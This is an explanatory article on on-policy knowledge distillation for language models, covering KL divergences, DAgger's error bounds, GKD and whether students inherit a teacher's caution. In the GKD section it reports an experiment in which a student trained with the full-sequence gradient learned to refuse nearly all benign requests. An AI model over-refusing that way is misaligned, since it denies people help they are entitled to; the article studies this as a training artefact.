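# On-Policy Distillation: Training a Student Model on Its Own Mistakes

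## Distillation, and why it matters who wrote the training text

On-policy distillation trains one language model, the student, with the help of another, the teacher. The student writes its own answers to a set of prompts. The teacher scores those answers token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and training moves the student towards what the teacher would have written at each point. In the older, off-policy form, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to reproduce them. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), developers use distillation to move a large model's abilities into a smaller one, to merge several specialised models, and to teach behaviour that at first requires extra instructions in the prompt.

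Much of the research into on-policy distillation measures whether the student gets better at mathematics or science. A separate question is whether the student also picks up the teacher's behavior, such as its caution or readiness to refuse, and whether it copies that behavior more faithfully than a student trained only on the teacher's text.

### What a teacher's probabilities contain

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes the prompt and everything written so far, which together form the prefix, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. It then adds that token to the prefix and repeats the calculation. After "The capital of France is", almost all of the probability is on "Paris". After "My favourite city is", it is spread over dozens of names. The finished text contains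 only the chosen tokens, not their probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether the model was nearly certain of a token or found others about as likely.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the lost part is worth teaching. Their example is an image classifier looking at a BMW. It gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than the probability of "carrot", and that ratio holds information about how the classifier generalises. They therefore trained small networks to match a large network's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. When the teacher is so confident that the small probabilities all but vanish, a "temperature" T brings them up. Each score z is divided by T before the conversion, so that

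probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

and a larger T gives a flatter distribution.

On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained on the correct labels alone made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still recognised most of the 1,010 threes in the test, and after the researchers corrected a single number, its bias against answering "3", it missed only 14 of them. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. A student can thus learn things from a teacher's probabilities that no training example shows, including bad habits.

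Distillation is harder for text because an answer is a long sequence of choices. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared two versions for machine translation. In word-level distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's next-word distribution at each position of an existing human translation. In sequence-level distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's distribution over complete translations. There are far too many possible translations to sum over, so Kim and Rush replaced the distribution with the single best translation that a search through the teacher's likely outputs could find. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training set, and trained the student on those translations as if a person had written them.

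By their measurement, a single output of this kind held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German and English, and 2.3% for Thai and English. Even so, the sequence-level students beat the word-level ones on English to German and did about equally well on Thai to English. Supervised fine-tuning on teacher-written text applies the same recipe to today's language models. The student learns to predict the tokens of fixed examples, without access to the teacher's probabilities.

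### A slip in line two

Suppose the prompt asks how many eggs are left when a shop has 14 boxes of 6 and 9 eggs break. The teacher's solution has three lines: there are 14 × 6 eggs; 14 × 6 = 84; 84 − 9 = 75. A student trained on many such solutions learns what to write after a correct second line. When it later generates its own solution, it writes 14 × 6 = 74 on the second line. The teacher's correct solutions contain no prefix with this error, so training hasn't shown the student whether to continue to 74 − 9 = 65 or go back and check.

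That is off-policy training, because the student did not write the prefixes. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule that picks the next action, which here is the model that picks the next token. In on-policy training, the student writes the solution, including the mistake, and the teacher gives its probabilities at each of the student's prefixes. After "14 × 6 =", the teacher gives the student's 74 a very low probability, so the student is penalized at the point of the mistake. After the mistake, the teacher's probabilities give the student a target for what to do next. It is less certain that this target is good, since the teacher would seldom have produced that prefix itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own answers, but its reward is often a single score for the whole answer, which does not show where the mistake was.

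Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described how a model reads the true previous token in training but reads the one it has just generated in use. Their remedy was to feed the model more of its own tokens as training went on. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called the problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to text from the data and never to its own predictions. They also found that the remedy was flawed because the target at each step was still the next word of the reference text, whatever the model had written. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the training target is a second "walk". A useful correction has to come from something that can respond to what the student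 actually wrote. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains machines from expert demonstrations, had already addressed this problem by having the expert label the situations that the learner gets into, and a teacher model can serve as that expert for text.

Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested it by giving a model trained on Wikipedia articles four kinds of 100-token prefix: real text, the model's own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors compounded, a bad prefix should have led to bad output, but the model wrote fairly good text even after shuffled prefixes. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured the total mismatch between the small model GPT-2 and a reference model over passages of up to 512 tokens. When GPT-2 always chose its most probable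 token, the total was 61% higher than its errors on real text would predict if they did not build up. When it sampled at random from its probabilities, the total was 39% higher. The reference was itself a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, so these figures measure drift from a closely related model and provide little direct evidence about quality. Both findings can be true, because a model may return to fluent prose without returning to what the reference would have written.

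*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides closer evidence for the arithmetic slip. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100, counting a turn as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as they planted more errors. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the record had no errors, did worse when it contained them. The researchers' explanation is that a language model produces the most likely continuation of its context, which is another mistake when the context is full of mistakes.

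Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trained these models to focus on getting the task right, or because removing earlier reasoning from the context made each turn more independent. So models' sensitivity to their own errors is common but not inevitable, and training them on their own output may help reduce it.

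### Forward and reverse KL

To train on a teacher's probabilities, one needs a number for how far the student's are from them. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which comes in two directions. Write p(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some prefix and q(v) for the student's. Then, summing over the whole vocabulary,

forward KL = Σ p(v) · log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

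reverse KL = Σ q(v) · log [ q(v) / p(v) ]

Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero when the teacher's and student's distributions are identical, and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights the differences between the distributions by the teacher's probabilities, while reverse KL uses the student's, so the two can rank a pair of students in opposite orders.

In this simplified example, the reply to a harmful request can begin with only three tokens. The teacher assigns probabilities of 0.49 to "Sorry", 0.49 to "Unfortunately" and 0.02 to "Sure". Student A assigns them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and Student B assigns them 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The table below shows each token's contribution, calculated with natural logarithms. Because the entries are rounded, their sum may differ from the row's total by 0.01.

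| | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, student A | −0.30 | 1.12 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| Forward KL, student B | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL, student A | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Reverse KL, student B | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Forward KL puts B closer to the teacher. Nearly all of A's penalty comes from "Unfortunately", which the teacher would write half the time and A hardly ever. Reverse KL puts A closer, because B places a third of its probability on "Sure", which the teacher almost never writes. The peaks of a distribution are its modes, and here the teacher has two. People call forward KL mode-covering because it penalises a student for missing any peak, even if covering them all means putting probability in the gaps between them. They call reverse KL mode-seeking because a student can score well by concentrating on one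 peak and giving little probability to anything the teacher rarely writes.

In this case the mode-seeking student, A, is also the safer one. It refuses 95% of the time, compared with 67% for B and 98% for the teacher, and it hardly matters which polite word opens the refusal. But whether losing a peak is harmless depends on what the peaks represent. If the teacher's two likely openings were a direct answer and a question to clear up an ambiguity, a student like A would learn only one of them.

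The direction of the KL divergence matters only when the student is some way from the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the two directions produce the same updates, to a first approximation, near a perfect match. A student that starts close to its teacher and can copy it therefore learns the same thing from either. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that in practice a small student usually cannot copy a much larger teacher exactly.

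The mode-seeking picture also has limits. It comes from textbook exercises that fit a single bell curve to two. Zucchet and Linderman instead used a toy language model and tracked entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A student trained to its optimum with forward KL had higher average entropy than its teacher, and the difference exactly equaled the mismatch left after training. Reverse KL usually lowered entropy, but raised it when the student had too many prefixes to fit or the teacher's own distribution was very flat. In their experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised average entropy.

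### Abilities, dispositions and a fair comparison

A capability is a task that a model can complete, while a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Two models may be equally able to write a convincing phishing email, but only one will do it on request. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, draws the same distinction between capabilities and propensities. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also asks them to consider propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as a source of risk beyond capabilities.

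There is good reason to expect that grading a student on its own text passes on dispositions better than having it imitate the teacher's text, and the reason is the same as for the arithmetic slip. A cautious teacher refuses a dangerous request in its first sentence, so its text contains no case of a writer who began to comply and then stopped. A student that has just written "Sure, here is how" therefore has no example to follow. On-policy training supplies the teacher's probabilities for the next token at that point.

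There are also reasons for doubt. Imitation seems to pass on some dispositions, such as confidence, very easily. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 research post by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence from its text, but not necessarily its accuracy. The teacher is also a language model, with the sensitivity to context that Sinha and colleagues measured. After the student writes two reckless paragraphs, the teacher's own probabilities may favour a third reckless one.

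This is hard to settle by experiment because four things tend to change together when researchers compare the two kinds of training. The first two are who wrote the text and the direction of the KL. Fine-tuning on teacher text amounts to minimizing forward KL, while on-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, explain that this pairing is partly for convenience. If the teacher scores only the token that was written, a token drawn from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of forward KL, and one drawn from the student gives an unbiased estimate of reverse KL. If probabilities for the full vocabulary are available, either direction works on either kind of text.

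Another separate choice is how much of the teacher's distribution to give the student. If student B writes "Sure" and the teacher scores only that token, the student gets a large penalty but doesn't learn that the teacher would have split its probability between "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Song and Zheng note that such a penalty raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them, so the score of a token the student gives little probability barely rises. Full-vocabulary supervision gives the student the teacher's probability for every token.

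The last variable is whether teacher and student share a starting point, such as the same base model. A student can imitate text from any model, but comparing probabilities token by token is easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens, so Piskorz and colleagues took each teacher and student from one family. On-policy experiments therefore tend to use related models. Related models also start closer together, and the KL direction matters least when the two models are close.

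On-policy distillation tends to leave students with less varied output, apparently because of the KL direction rather than because students train on their own text. Zucchet and Linderman trained a small Qwen3 student on mathematics problems with all four combinations of text source and KL direction. Reverse KL lowered the student's entropy and forward KL raised it, whoever had written the text. Training on its own text slightly raised the student's entropy, but KL direction had an effect two to three times as large. Each combination ran only once per teacher, but the pattern held for all three teachers. Researchers could similarly misattribute a change in a student's caution to on-policy training if they don't hold the other three variables fixed.

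## DAgger: an expert labels the situations the learner gets into

In a typical imitation-learning problem, a person steers a car round a track while a computer records each camera image and the matching steering. The computer then learns to predict the steering from the image. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, and it corresponds to fine-tuning a student on a teacher's text.

Behaviour cloning can fail because the learner's steering determines what it sees next. If it drifts towards the edge of the track, the camera shows views that the expert never recorded, because the expert stayed in the middle. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can then compound, with a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon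 and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches.

### The quadratic and linear bounds

Ross and colleagues treat a task as a series of T steps. At each step the learner is in a state, such as the current image, and its policy picks an action. Each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the car is off the track. Suppose the learner has copied the expert well enough to pick a different action in only a fraction e of the states that the expert visits. Letting the learner drive can still be expensive:

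1. The learner has T chances to slip, with an average probability of e each, so the probability that it slips at some point is at most T·e.
2. After a slip, it may be in a state unlike any in its training data, where its error rate could be anything. At worst it pays the full cost at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those.
3. Its expected extra cost is therefore at most T·e × T, or T²·e.

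With T = 50 and e = 0.01, the bound is 25, half the maximum possible loss for a run. Actual losses are often lower, but they can grow quadratically with T. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for a very simple task, in which the learner must repeat its previous yes-or-no answer. One slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip reverses the error. For the same T and e, the formula gives about 9.4 wrong answers on average, compared with 0.5 if each slip affected only its own step.

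Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction e of the states that the learner itself visits. Ross and colleagues imagine a series of runs in which the learner drives for the first k steps and the expert drives the rest. At k = 0 the expert drives the whole way, and at k = 50 the learner does. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, because the expert still finishes the run. The learner's action differs from the expert's with average probability e, and each mistake loses at most u steps if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up the T changes gives a total loss of at most u·T·e, which is 0.5u in the example. If the expert needs two steps to recover from a mistake, the learner loses at most 1 step instead of 25.

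That comparison makes the linear bound look better than it is, because a 1% error rate is harder to reach on the learner's states than on the expert's states. The learner's states are more varied, especially early in training, and they change whenever the learner does.

### The DAgger loop

DAgger gets the learner's error down on its own states by repeating a short loop:

1. Record some of the expert's runs and train a first policy on them.
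2. Run a mixture of the expert and the current policy. At each step, carry out the expert's action with probability β and the learner's otherwise.
3. For every state on the way, record the action that the expert would choose there, whichever of them was in control.
4. Add these pairs to all the data from earlier rounds and retrain on the whole set.
5. Go back to step 2 with a smaller β. After the last round, keep the policy that performs best on validation runs.

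The mixture is optional. An early policy can make so many mistakes that it fills the data with states a better policy would never reach. Letting the expert choose some of the actions prevents this. In the simplest version, the expert acts only in the first round. The theory requires only that the average β shrink towards zero over the rounds.

The guarantee holds because, if the learner retrains on all the data so far and the loss function is suitably curved, its average loss over the changing datasets approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. DAgger tests each policy on states that policy has just visited, so a low average loss means at least one policy does well on its own states. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to u·T. The guarantee is useful only if some policy can do well on all the collected data, so a learner too simple for the task will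 still fail.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, Ross and colleagues trained a linear model to steer from a 25-by-19-pixel image, with a human as the expert. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which blends policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

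In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The researchers measured how far Mario got in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger averaged 2,980 when the expert played only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the control halved each round. Behaviour cloning stopped improving at a much shorter distance, with Mario often stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from well before an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of what to do when pressed up against one. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but the expert then labelled that position.

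Handwriting recognition is the task closest to text generation. The learner read about 6,600 words one character at a time, using its guess for the previous character as a clue. Accuracy was 82% when it ignored the previous character, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous character, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small, probably because a wrong guess affected only a small part of the next input, which still included the image of the next letter.

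All the learners in these experiments were linear models, and the expert in the Mario experiment could use information that the learner did not have. These learners could not have copied their experts exactly, however many demonstrations they saw, which affects how far the results apply to other learners.

### What the expert must be able to do

How useful the linear bound is depends on u. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1. It also stays small if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, a property researchers call recoverability. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can approach T, which brings 0.5u back up to about 25. In the kart game, a fall didn't ruin the run because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track.

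The expert also has to know the right action in states it would never reach itself. A planner that reads the game's internal state can work this out wherever Mario is standing, but a teacher model has no comparable way to find the right answer, and a bad prefix may mislead it. Song and Zheng therefore treat the teacher's reliability on student prefixes as a question that DAgger's theory leaves open.

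*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tests recoverability almost exactly as the proof defines it. The experiment took language-model agents to the late states where the untrained student disagreed most with its teacher, then let the teacher take over. In every environment, the teacher did better than the student from the same states. But in on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores what the student does. A teacher that could recover from a bad state may still give unreliable scores in the middle of a run, and there is separate evidence that some teachers do.

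### When plain copying is enough

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for consulting the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying can avoid the quadratic penalty if it uses log loss, the loss already used in supervised fine-tuning of language models. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. Its sum over a demonstration measures how much probability the learner gives to the expert's entire sequence of actions, so training controls how often the learner would depart from the expert's choices anywhere in a run.

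A small example shows why the length of the run can drop out of the calculation. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the learner has to choose among 1,000 policies of this kind, one of which is the expert's. A policy that departs from the expert in at least 1% of runs has at most a 0.99^1,000 chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of agreeing with the expert throughout 1,000 demonstrations. There are fewer than 1,000 such policies, so the chance that any of them fits all the data is below 5%. None of these probabilities depends on the number of steps per run. A learner that picks a policy fitting all the data therefore has more than a 95% chance of getting one that goes wrong in fewer than 1% of runs. If each run has 50 steps, that policy makes at most 0.5 mistakes per run on average.

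The old bound is still correct. If the learner goes wrong in 1% of 50-step runs, e is about 0.0002, and T²·e is also 0.5. But a longer demonstration contains more labelled steps, so e itself can fall as T rises, which the quadratic argument leaves out.

In general, for a deterministic expert, the extra cost of copying is at most a constant times

R · log(number of policies) / number of demonstrations

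where R is the largest possible total reward for a run. The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- The same policy must serve every step, as a language model's weights do. With separate parameters for each step, the logarithm grows with T and the quadratic penalty can return.
- R must not grow too fast. If every step can cost up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows linearly. If the run earns a single score at the end, the length does not matter at all.
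- If the expert chooses at random among several actions, as a language model does, the guarantee is weaker. The loss then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times the data.

Under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better in the worst case.

Distilling a much larger teacher into a small student often breaks the first condition. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined learners that saw less of the task than their expert did. The loss from behaviour cloning depended strongly on the length of the task, and DAgger's less so. Foster and colleagues had found that length had little effect in similar tasks where the learner could represent its expert. *To Distill or Decide?* therefore concludes that errors compound mainly because the learner cannot represent the expert, and less because it has too few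 demonstrations.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when the learner cannot represent the expert, next-token prediction can multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with sequence length. In the worst case, efficient algorithms are unlikely to do much better from demonstrations alone. The paper leaves open whether consulting the expert during training would help.

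But a limited student cannot be the whole explanation, because on-policy distillation also beats fine-tuning when student and teacher have the same architecture. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that the teacher is often a noisy version of the expert one would like to copy. At each step, the teacher takes a random wrong action with probability η. A demonstration then shows what the clean expert would do late in a run only if no earlier noise has knocked it off course. The number of demonstrations that copying needs to match the clean expert grows in proportion to (1 − η)^(−(T + 2)). For T = 50, that factor is about 1.7 when η is 0.01 and about 110,000 when η is 0.2. If the learner instead visits the states itself and asks the noisy expert at each one, the number of rounds it needs grows at most with the square of T. The general version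 of this result assumes that the learner knows how the noise behaves.

Their experiments fit both accounts. On a task of adding 31 numbers modulo 7, where the student could represent a noise-free teacher, it learned fastest by copying. On school mathematics problems, with a student about a quarter of its teacher's size, every on-policy method clearly beat copying. But when Sriraman and colleagues gave the adding teacher a 20% chance of error per token, with random tokens after any error, the student learned nothing from copying. It also learned nothing from standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions. Only a variant in which the student always wrote its most probable token succeeded, reaching perfect accuracy. A student that samples at random probably makes an error early and then receives random labels for the rest of its answer, so visiting its own states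 doesn't help.

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that such results show when consulting the expert helps but do not explain why on-policy distillation can become unstable on long answers.

### From driving to text

The theory carries over to language models almost term by term. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, the expert is the teacher, and T is the length of the answer in tokens. Letting the learner choose the actions while the expert labels the states it reaches corresponds to on-policy distillation. The quadratic bound is a worst-case estimate of the harm from exposure bias.

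The procedures differ in some details. DAgger's expert names one action, while a teacher model can give a probability for every token. DAgger also keeps the data from all earlier rounds, whereas strict on-policy distillation uses only rollouts from the current student. Song and Zheng note that older rollouts become outdated as the student changes, even if the teacher scores them again.

A bigger difference is that many language tasks give one score for the whole answer. If a wrong final number loses 1 point, a run of any length can lose at most 1 point. Copying with an error rate of 0.01 over 50 tokens then loses at most T·e = 0.5 points, and a student with the same error rate on its own prefixes loses at most 0.5u points, where u is at most 1. At equal error rates, any advantage in the bounds has to come from the teacher's ability to recover from the student's mistakes. After the student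 writes "14 × 6 = 74", the mistake lowers the expected score by almost nothing if the teacher would reliably go back and correct it, and by the full point if the teacher would carry on to 65.

Recovery is also more limited in text. A car can return to the middle of the track, but the student can't remove a token it has already written and can only add a correction. A correction is enough when the score depends on the final answer, but not when the early text is itself harmful, as the first half of a recipe for poison might be.

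The linear bound gives only a limited guarantee that a student will inherit its teacher's dispositions. It holds for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, including one that counts harmful replies instead of wrong answers. A student that seldom departs from a cautious teacher on its own rollouts would therefore be nearly as cautious, provided that u is small and the prompts resemble those used in training. The bound does not apply to other kinds of prompts. If developers distil only on mathematics problems, a low error rate on those problems does not limit how the student responds to a request for a phishing email. Even on familiar prompts, e is an average over all tokens. At 1%, the student differs from its teacher on about one token per hundred, and that token may determine whether it complies or refuses, as when it writes "Sure" instead of "Sorry".

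## Generalized knowledge distillation: the teacher grades the student's own text

In *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020) adapted DAgger to text generation and called their method ImitKD. They first tested whether a teacher can make up for a student's weaker start to a text. A small recurrent network began translating German sentences into English, and a larger Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) finished the translations. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The small network alone scored 28.6, the Transformer alone 33.8, and the two together 31.4. The teacher could therefore partly make up for the student's openings.

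ImitKD trains the student on source sentences with fixed translations, but with some probability it replaces a fixed translation with the student's own. That probability starts close to zero, because an untrained student writes poorly, and rises during training. At each prefix, the target is either the teacher's most probable next token or its full next-token distribution. Unlike DAgger, ImitKD builds each batch afresh, so training steps don't need more compute as training goes on.

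The table shows BLEU scores for a three-layer student on German to English. The teacher scored 34.4.

| Text the student trained on | Target is a single token | Target is the teacher's full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 30.0 | 34.2 |
| Teacher's translations | 33.0 | 34.3 |
| Mixture of human and student translations | 34.1 | 34.8 |

Student text helped in both columns, but much less when the student learned from the teacher's full distribution. In that case, even a student trained on human translations nearly matched the teacher. Student text helped most on long sentences, as the theory of compounding errors predicts, and when data were scarce. On English-to-German translation, mixing student text with the teacher's translations beat using the teacher's translations alone by 0.4 points with 4.5 million sentence pairs, and by 1.5 points with 4% of that data.

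### The objective and the training loop

ImitKD always used forward KL or its single-token version. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *GKD*, proposed generalized knowledge distillation, which makes both the divergence and the share of student text free choices. Write λ for the share of student text and D for the divergence. For an answer of L tokens, the mismatch is the average over its prefixes:

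mismatch(answer) = (1/L) · Σₙ D(teacher's next-token probabilities at prefix n, student's at prefix n)

The training objective is then

loss = (1 − λ) · average mismatch on fixed answers + λ · average mismatch on the student's own answers

The fixed answers can come from people or from the teacher. The loop that minimises the loss is short:

```
given:   teacher T, student S, prompts X, fixed answers Y
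choose:  student share λ, divergence D, learning rate

repeat:
    draw u at random between 0 and 1
    if u ≤ λ:
        take a batch of prompts from X
        sample one answer to each from S
    else:
        take a batch of prompts and answers from X and Y
    treat the answers as fixed text
    at every prefix of every answer:
        compute the next-token probabilities of T and S
        compute D between them
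    loss = D averaged over prefixes, then over answers
    adjust the weights of S slightly to lower the loss
```

At each prefix, D compares two whole distributions, so it doesn't depend on which token the student draws there. In the egg problem, the loss after "14 × 6 =" is the same whether the student writes 74 or 84 next. The drawn token affects the loss only by changing the later prefixes.

Older methods correspond to particular settings:

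| Method | Student share λ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised distillation | 0 | Forward KL |
| ImitKD | Rises during training; Agarwal and colleagues used 0.5 in their comparisons | Forward KL |
| On-policy distillation with forward KL | 1 | Forward KL |
| On-policy GKD | 1 | Any |

Supervised fine-tuning is the first row without the teacher's probabilities: the target puts all the probability on the token in the text.

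During training, the teacher only scores the student's answers, which takes much less compute than generating text. On arithmetic problems, training on answers sampled from the student took 1.8 to 2.2 times as much compute as training on fixed answers, and the ratio was higher for larger students.

### What "treat the answers as fixed text" leaves out

Changing the student's weights affects the loss on its own text by changing both its probabilities at the prefixes in the batch and which prefixes it will reach. GKD passes no gradient through the sampling step, so each update accounts only for the change in probabilities at the prefixes already in the batch.

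*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) shows exactly what is omitted for reverse KL. It starts from the exact gradient for complete answers, in which each token gets credit or blame for the mismatch at its own position and every later one. Dropping the later positions leaves the gradient with the visited prefixes held fixed. Zucchet and Linderman note that this shortcut biases the gradient but makes it much less noisy. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a trial of the full gradient showed no measurable gain to justify the extra complexity.

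The missing term would reward the student for steering towards text on which it will later agree with the teacher. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, show that this can distort a student's caution. Under the full gradient, the student's target for a token is no longer the teacher's probability. It is proportional to

teacher's probability × exp(−mismatch over the rest of the answer)

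Suppose a teacher refuses a harmless request 17.5% of the time and answers it 82.5% of the time. Refusals are short and formulaic, so let the later mismatch between student and teacher be 1 after the opening of a refusal and 5 after the opening of a helpful answer. The weights are 0.175 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.064 for refusing and 0.825 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.006 for answering, so the student's target is to refuse about 92% of the time. This distortion fades only as the student learns to match the teacher on the rest of the helpful answer.

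Strauss and colleagues found this in practice. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher that refused 17.5% of the benign ones. With the full gradient for complete answers, the student learned to refuse nearly all the benign requests. With the token-level loss that GKD uses, it refused fewer benign requests and more harmful ones, so both rates moved towards the teacher's. This held for forward KL, reverse KL and a Jensen–Shannon divergence. The experiment is direct evidence that on-policy distillation can pass on a pattern of refusals, but it had no group trained on the teacher's text, so we can't tell whether imitation would have done as well.

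The same steering can also help when a problem has two valid solutions and the student can already carry out only one of them as the teacher would. The full gradient moves the student towards that solution, while token-level training pushes it towards whichever solution the teacher uses more often, even if that one is harder for the student to learn.

### Moving between forward and reverse KL

Besides the two KL directions, Agarwal and colleagues tried the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD. It compares the teacher's distribution P and the student's distribution Q with a blend of the two, M, rather than directly with each other. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the blend:

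M = β · P + (1 − β) · Q

JSD(β) = β · KL(P‖M) + (1 − β) · KL(Q‖M)

Here KL(P‖M) averages over P, and KL(Q‖M) over Q. When β is close to 0, M is almost the student's distribution, so the second term nearly vanishes and the first is about β times the forward KL. When β is close to 1, M is almost the teacher's distribution, so the first term nearly vanishes and the second is about (1 − β) times the reverse KL. Forward KL grows without limit as the student's probability for one of the teacher's tokens approaches zero, but JSD stays bounded because M always contains some of both distributions.

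The earlier example of a reply to a harmful request shows the shift. The teacher split its probability between "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Student A nearly always wrote "Sorry", while student B wrote "Sure" a third of the time. JSD shrinks towards zero as β approaches 0 or 1, so the table shows JSD divided by β(1 − β) to put every row on the same scale.

| Divergence from the teacher | Student A | Student B | Closer to the teacher |
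|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.80 | 0.32 | B |
| JSD(0.1) | 0.71 | 0.33 | B |
| JSD(0.5) | 0.55 | 0.39 | B |
| JSD(0.9) | 0.49 | 0.55 | A |
| Reverse KL | 0.48 | 0.67 | A |

The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's open-source training library follows the same convention, where 0 gives approximately forward KL and 1 gives approximately reverse KL.

A divergence between forward and reverse KL in value can still behave like reverse KL in training. Strauss and colleagues show that reverse KL and JSD both multiply the update to each token's score by the student's current probability for that token. Suppose the teacher gives "Sorry" and "Sure" equal probability, and the student writes "Sorry" once in 10,000 replies. By their formulas, the first update raises the score for "Sorry" more than 500 times as much under forward KL as under reverse KL. JSD(0.5) raises it even less than reverse KL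 does.

They tested this on 96 Python functions released after the student model, so the student rarely wrote their names. Forward KL and a plain average of forward and reverse KL quickly brought the student up to the teacher's rate of naming the right function. Reverse KL and JSD were far slower. On mathematics problems the students could already partly solve, reverse KL matched or beat forward KL, and its advantage grew with the size of the teacher. Reverse KL mostly strengthened tokens to which the student already gave high probability, while forward KL also pushed it towards reasoning it may not have been able to complete. The function-name experiment is probably the better guide for dispositions that depend on words the student almost never writes, such as refusals from a model that always complies.

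### Summaries, translations and arithmetic

Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiments on T5 models, which are small by today's standards. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. They first fine-tuned the teacher and student on each task, so the student could already write passable answers when distillation began. They compared student shares of 0, 0.5 and 1 with forward KL, reverse KL, JSD(0.1) and JSD(0.9). Their baselines included fine-tuning, supervised distillation and ImitKD.

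For summarisation, they used XSum, a set of news articles with human-written summaries, and scored the results with ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in pairs of words. The teacher scored 22. Before distillation, the students scored 13.4, 17.9 and 19.6, from smallest to largest, when always choosing their most probable token. Training only on student text did best. With 0.5% of the articles and no human summaries, on-policy GKD beat both supervised distillation and ImitKD trained on the full dataset.

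In English-to-German translation, the gain in BLEU score from on-policy GKD was 53% larger than the gain from ImitKD, averaged over the two smaller students. But the students had little room to improve, so the gains were small in absolute terms. The teacher scored about 28, only about 2.5 points above the smallest student's starting score and roughly a point or less above the next one's.

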